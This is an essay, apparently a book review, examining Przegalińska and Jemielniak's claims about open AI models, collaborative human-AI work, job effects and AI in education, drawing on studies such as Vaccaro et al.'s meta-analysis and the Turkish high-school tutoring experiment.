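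Przegalińska and Jemielniak were right about open models early, when those models were still clearly worse than closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a combined score of 75.7 and Llama 2, the open model Meta released a few months after the book, a score of 39.9. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The true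 gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, companies may have had equally good private models earlier.

Open models remain close behind closed ones, but the lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. A three-month delay will hardly matter to a shoemaker answering emails, but it will matter to a firm whose work needs the best model. The newsletter Interconnects describes a balance in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), it predicts more investment in efficient open models for particular domains, which would suit focused firms.

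A copy of a model is of little use without a computer that can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), 500 times as many as GPT-J. At one byte per weight, it fills 3 terabytes of memory, almost 200 times what an office computer with 16 gigabytes has. Most small firms will therefore rent the hardware even if the model is free, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together have more than half of the world's cloud market. Amazon also gives away the leading American open model, so it supplies both a free model and the rented computers to run it on.

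The "technological oligopoly" that worries Przegalińska and Jemielniak has therefore partly shifted from models to the computers that run them. Open weights still help because several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer can leave a host that raises its prices. A customer using a closed model has to accept the developer's terms or rebuild on a different model.

### Too much data and too little

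In their summary of "Collaborative AI", Przegalińska and Jemielniak write that some firms have so much data that they learn nothing useful from it, while many small and medium-sized firms complain that they cannot get good data. They add that many small datasets are useless for AI, and they promise examples of failures caused by false correlations.

Too much data makes false correlations more likely. Suppose an analyst compares shoe sales with 1,000 unrelated series, such as rainfall and the price of coffee, and accepts any correlation that chance would produce only 5% of the time. About 50 of the series will pass. A model that looks for patterns does much the same thing faster. Analysts usually guard against this by testing each pattern on data the model has not seen, and by running an experiment before spending much money on it.

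Language models have eased the shortage of data for some tasks. A model already trained on a vast amount of text may need only a few examples to sort a firm's complaints, whereas older methods needed thousands. But the model cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, such as where the soles cracked.

Przegalińska and Jemielniak also mention data minimalism as an alternative approach. EU law already requires firms to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. Data minimalism is compatible with the claim that unique data matter more than ever, because data can be unique without being plentiful. For the shoemaker, 2,000 careful reports from nurses may be worth more than a record of every click on its website.

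### Will AI become as ordinary as the internet?

Przegalińska and Jemielniak expect that people will one day see AI as they now see the internet, as obvious and everywhere. They write that nobody uses the internet as a tool of competitive advantage and that firms compete on equal terms there. This is hard to reconcile with their warnings to firms that are slow to adopt AI. If everyone will eventually have AI and it will give nobody an advantage, a firm could save its money and wait.

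One possible resolution is that the advantage is real but temporary. In that case, an early investment has to pay for itself quickly or leave the firm with something that lasts. Porter made a similar argument in his 2001 article "Strategy and the Internet", which Przegalińska and Jemielniak list in their bibliography. He argued that as all companies adopted the internet, it would stop being an advantage in itself, and the differences between firms would come from older strengths such as distinctive products and good operations.

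Equal access to the internet has not led to equal results for firms. Almost any shop can open a website, but few rivals can challenge the positions that Amazon and Google built online with warehouses, data and huge numbers of users. Equal access to AI probably won't lead to equal results either.

Having the best model may already give almost no advantage to firms that only use AI. Raschka's three months refers to the lead that a company selling a model has over those that give one away. Its customers don't get that lead over their rivals, who can subscribe on the same day. If every shoemaker uses AI to answer its emails for $400 a year, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to people who buy shoes. A shoemaker that knows where the soles of nurses' shoes crack will still be able to sell something its rivals don't.

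## People and AI working together in firms and universities

If competing firms can all rent the same models, how well their employees work with them matters more. Przegalińska and Jemielniak discuss this in the chapter "Collaborative AI", which is twelve pages long in the Polish edition. In their summary of the chapter, they assume that joint work between people and AI will prevail over automation. This is both advice to managers and a prediction about jobs, and the evidence for the prediction is mixed.

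### What makes AI collaborative

Przegalińska explains collaborative AI at more length in a chapter she wrote alone for Będkowski, Brdulak and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Megatrend Shaping Education* (2022), a report from the Educational Research Institute in Warsaw. The chapter shares some wording on language models with the book. Drawing on work by Janin Koch and Antti Oulasvirta, she describes collaborative AI as something people can productively cooperate with, and not only as a powerful tool. Its designers begin with what people need and can already do. The system should then assess the situation, observe its users, anticipate their actions and needs, and act accordingly. The aim is synergy, meaning value that would not exist without the collaboration.

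A shoemaker who wants an advertisement for nurses' shoes could use AI in several ways. If software writes and publishes the advertisement without human involvement, that is automation. If a copywriter writes it and runs a spellchecker, the software is a tool. If a model writes it and the copywriter only clicks "approve", the copywriter is a supervisor. The work is collaborative when each side's contribution changes the other's. For example, a question from the model about nurses' complaints might lead the copywriter to mention cracked soles, and one of the model's next suggestions might give the copywriter a better idea. The same model can be used in each case, so "collaborative" describes a way of working more than a kind of software.

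Przegalińska bases her account of how people and AI can work on the ideas of Thomas Malone of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, where she did postdoctoral research. People and AI can work in parallel, independently or on separate parts of a project. They can also depend on each other, as when a doctor verifies an AI system's diagnosis. Malone thinks full cooperation is the most desirable, with people using the kinds of intelligence they excel at and specialised AI widening what they can consider. Przegalińska's examples of full cooperation, AlphaGo and AlphaStar, are odd. Both found new ways to play strategy games, which human players could then adopt, but those players were learning from an opponent rather than working with a partner.

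Przegalińska also quotes a definition of cooperation from psychology, in which people work together towards an outcome they all desire. A language model probably doesn't desire anything, so "partner" is a loose description at best. She allows for this when she writes that people and AI should be partners "to some extent".

The case for collaborative AI combines the claims that AI cannot replace workers, that it should not, and that people and AI together do better than either alone. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

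### Can AI replace workers?

In her 2022 chapter, Przegalińska writes that AI cannot currently replace human workers, though it can make them more productive and even more satisfied. Her evidence on jobs is mostly forecasts, and they disagree. In one, AI displaces about a third of the world's jobs within a decade, while the OECD's AI observatory expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. She sides with the optimists, partly because the firms that pioneered AI had not cut jobs on balance.

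Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. It may also be too low, because it misses jobs that firms cut by leaving vacancies unfilled. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but few laid-off copywriters will find work in construction.

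American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). So AI has not caused mass unemployment, though it seems to have replaced some workers. Goldman thinks it is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Przegalińska and Jemielniak chose marketing for their case study of language models.

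AI can also eliminate jobs even if it can't do any whole job. Suppose the shoemaker employs four people in marketing and AI does a quarter of each person's work. Three people can now do what four did. The fourth keeps the job only if the firm wants about a third more marketing than before, which it might, since marketing has become cheaper. WRKdefined's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble with a similar implication. People working alone with AI performed about as well as two-person teams without it. A manager could take that as a reason to give everyone AI or to halve the team.

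Przegalińska's later comments focus more on how people should adapt. In an interview with Lauterbach (2024), she called AI an amplifier and a co-pilot. Lauterbach asked how junior staff would learn if AI took over the basic analysis that used to train them. Przegalińska replied that organisations would consciously let people learn, even where the technology could take over completely, and that AI would act as a teacher and help juniors grow quickly. This is optimistic, because training costs a firm money now and the trained employee may leave for a competitor, so each firm has a reason to let others do the training.

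In June 2026 Przegalińska told naTemat, in *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?* ("A safe job for young people in the age of AI?"), that choosing a career only out of fear of AI is a mistake, because the choice should also reflect what work means in everyday life. By August the headline of naTemat's *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* ("Half of Poles can't keep up with AI") attributed to her the view that irreplaceability is a losing strategy. That is sensible advice if nobody can tell which skills will stay scarce, but it fits poorly with the claim that AI cannot replace workers. The article reports a June 2026 survey of 1,000 Polish adults, in which half felt at least sometimes that they could not keep up with AI. The share varied little with age, from 47 to 54%, but was 57% among women and 43% among men.

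### Should it?

Przegalińska says in brackets that AI should not replace workers, but does not argue for this in that passage. Whether AI should replace workers depends on what work is for and who ought to be responsible for decisions, so layoff counts cannot settle the question.

In the interview, Przegalińska told Lauterbach that she would not mind AI choosing a nearby restaurant for her, but that we must watch how decisions are made and consider where we want to rely on human agency, "with all the responsibilities attached". That is a reason to keep people in charge of decisions such as whom to hire or dismiss, where somebody must be able to explain and correct a mistake, but a much weaker reason to keep a person typing invoices. The better objection to replacing the typist is the loss of income, which a government could address through benefits or retraining without preserving the task.

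The hardest cases arise when keeping a person responsible for a decision makes the result worse. If an AI system diagnosed patients more accurately alone than with a doctor, keeping the doctor in charge would harm some patients. Experiments can help determine whether that ever happens.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers call the result augmentation if people working with AI score higher than people working alone, and synergy if they also score higher than AI alone. Collaborative AI is meant to produce synergy, but many studies test only for augmentation.

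Przegalinska, Triantoro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative AI in the workplace*, studied people and AI working together in marketing. An anonymised manuscript from October 2023, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration*, matches their study in subject and design, though the published figures may differ. The researchers recruited 94 students and professionals at a Polish business school and asked them to plan a campaign for a new chewing gum. They randomly assigned 51 people to work alone and 43 to work with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. They had set up the assistant to ask questions and give short answers so that users would converse with it instead of collecting finished text. Three marketing experts then rated the work from 1 to 5.

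| Task | With the assistant | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | 3.51 | 2.80 |
| Analysis of competitors | 3.33 | 2.06 |
| Portrait of a typical customer | 3.10 | 2.09 |
| Advertisement | 3.17 | 2.05 |
| Overall | 3.27 | 2.25 |

The overall difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. Some of it may reflect effort, since the participants were unpaid and used an average of only 20 of the 45 minutes they had for the tasks. The judges also agreed only moderately. Even so, this is good evidence of augmentation.

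Nobody gave the tasks to GPT-3.5 alone, so the result is not evidence of synergy. If the model could have scored 3.5 without help, working with the participants lowered its score. The researchers also did not compare their question-asking assistant with an ordinary chatbot, so they cannot say whether the collaborative design helped.

Two other conclusions in the manuscript go further than the data. The researchers recommend training in AI because participants who had used generative AI a lot did better on three of the four tasks than those who had never used it. But this comparison seems to include the people who worked without the assistant, so experience with AI may just be more common among people who are good at such tasks. The researchers also say that humans outperform AI in creative work, but the study had no AI-only group to compare them with, and the assistant helped with naming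 the product too. Part of their evidence is that people used more varied words than the chatbot, but short messages tend to repeat fewer words anyway.

The best starting point on synergy is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). It analyzes 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. Przegalińska had relied on Malone's hopes for synergy. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They usually did better than people alone, so augmentation was common and synergy rare.

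Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Clark (2024) discusses in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who saw the AI's answers therefore replaced correct ones with wrong ones more often than they corrected mistakes. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

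The kind of task mattered too. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something showed more promise, but only about a tenth of the results concerned them. In *Material for Thought*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) think researchers have mostly treated people as judges of AI output, which leaves little room for them as creators. They propose treating generative AI as a creative medium that people explore and shape. This approach suits the shoemaker's advertisement, since there is no single correct version to accept or reject.

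These experiments are dated, since nearly all of them used systems weaker than today's. Newer work in medicine shows that joint work can succeed, and that people easily mistake a contest between humans and AI for a test of how well they work together. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, explains that people and models make systematically different errors, which cancel out. This is real synergy, but software combined the separate answers, so no physician had to persuade a model or decide whether to trust it.

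Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which each worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The gaps are large enough that a hospital should take them seriously, but the study's comparison does not measure how well physicians would do with the system. That depends on which cases each side gets right. Someone who always knew which diagnosis to believe would be right on 83% of the hard cases if the physicians solved only cases the AI also solved, and on all of them if the physicians solved every case it missed.

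In practice, physicians do not always know whether to trust the system or their own judgment. With a gap this wide, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that giving a generalist the final say could lower accuracy. Testing this would require an experiment with a third group, made up of physicians using the system.

### Beyond the human in the loop

People often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", someone who can check or stop the system. EU law requires human oversight for many uses in hiring and education. Przegalińska thinks oversight is not enough, and the notice for her MIT Horizon webinar calls for moving "beyond supervision" to a partnership that draws on people's expertise, creativity and empathy.

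The experiments support the view that a supervisor who is worse at the task than the system can do harm, and that one who approves everything adds nothing. But they don't show that closer partnership would do better. The fake-review result could equally be a reason to take people out of that task.

Przegalińska's most practical suggestion is about building chatbots. She told Lauterbach that her team's work on them is all about thresholds, such as when the AI should ask more questions and when it should hand a task back. A shoe company could apply this to customer emails by letting the model answer routine questions about sizes and pass emails to an employee when its confidence is low. For this to work, low confidence must be a good predictor of mistakes, and the employee must be better than the model at answering the emails it passes on. The company can check both on a few hundred old emails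 before it starts.

### Education in the book and in the authors' other work

Despite the book's title, its introduction mentions education only once, in a list of sectors that already use AI. Przegalińska and Jemielniak explain more of their views on teaching in their chapters in the 2022 report.

In her chapter, Przegalińska sorts AI skills into four levels. At the lowest, people use simple interfaces that need no programming. People at the second level know enough programming and machine learning to adapt existing tools, those at the third can build large projects, and those at the fourth develop new algorithms. She considers the no-code tools especially important for spreading AI, because marketers or accountants can use them to build simple solutions for their own departments.

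The emphasis on the lowest level has held up, since language models now write programs from plain instructions. But all four levels of the ladder concern making or operating AI, and none covers the judgement needed to tell a good answer from a bad one. That judgement explained the different results for the birds and the hotel reviews, and a marketing student learns it mostly by studying marketing.

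In his chapter on digital teaching, Jemielniak argues that the main problem in education is staying motivated for years, especially in dull subjects, rather than access to knowledge, since libraries and Wikipedia are free. Teachers and classmates help students stay motivated by being in the same room. He therefore expects online courses to suit people who can motivate themselves, and favours blended learning, which combines classroom teaching with digital exercises.

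His example is InstaLing, a vocabulary practice platform he co-created, which nearly half a million students used each year. It uses spaced repetition, bringing back words the student keeps missing sooner than words the student knows well, ideally just before the student would forget them. Each student in a class therefore practises different words on a given day, which a teacher with thirty students could not arrange by hand.

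Jemielniak, a professor at a Warsaw business school, also expects universities to lose their hold on the market for MBAs and other postgraduate programmes as platforms such as Coursera come to control how courses reach students. He expects machine translation to expose domestic universities to global competitors.

### Learning with AI

When people in a firm use AI to write an advertisement, the result matters more than who wrote which sentence. A student's essay is valuable mainly because the student learns by writing it, so working with AI can improve the essay but leave the student having learned less.

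Jan Fazlagić, who edited the 2022 report, argues in his own chapter that AI is meant to reduce effort but learning requires it, so what counts as efficiency in business may be useless or harmful in a school. Jemielniak is more hopeful. He welcomes GitHub's programming assistant Copilot as a step towards learning by doing, because such tools will suggest correct solutions while a beginner works.

A large experiment mostly supports Fazlagić's side of this argument. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school who practised mathematics with GPT-4 or with only their books and notes. One group used an ordinary chat interface. Another used a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. During practice, the first group scored 48% higher than the pupils without AI, and the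 second scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because they had been asking it for solutions. The tutor group was an important exception. It did about as well as the pupils without AI, so the hints prevented the harm, but these pupils learned little more despite their much higher practice scores.

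An AI tutor did better than that in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), in which Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic with the tutor at home and another in a well-run class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the experiment covered only two lessons, with tests straight afterwards, and Harvard students are the sort of self-motivated learners for whom Jemielniak expects online teaching to work. Neither experiment measured the effects over a whole degree.

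At least 55% of Polish pupils already use AI to learn, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Jak AI wchodzi do szkoły* (2026) ("How AI is entering schools"). In Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert o świetnej pracy pisemnej studenta* (2026) ("An expert on a student's excellent written work"), Paweł Pyrka, responsible for digital innovation in education at SWPS University, warns that papers written with AI can create an illusion of competence, so universities must rethink how they check what students know.

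A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would leave graduates unprepared for offices that use it. A university could instead let students write with AI, then ask each of them to defend a paragraph the examiner picks, in person and without a screen.
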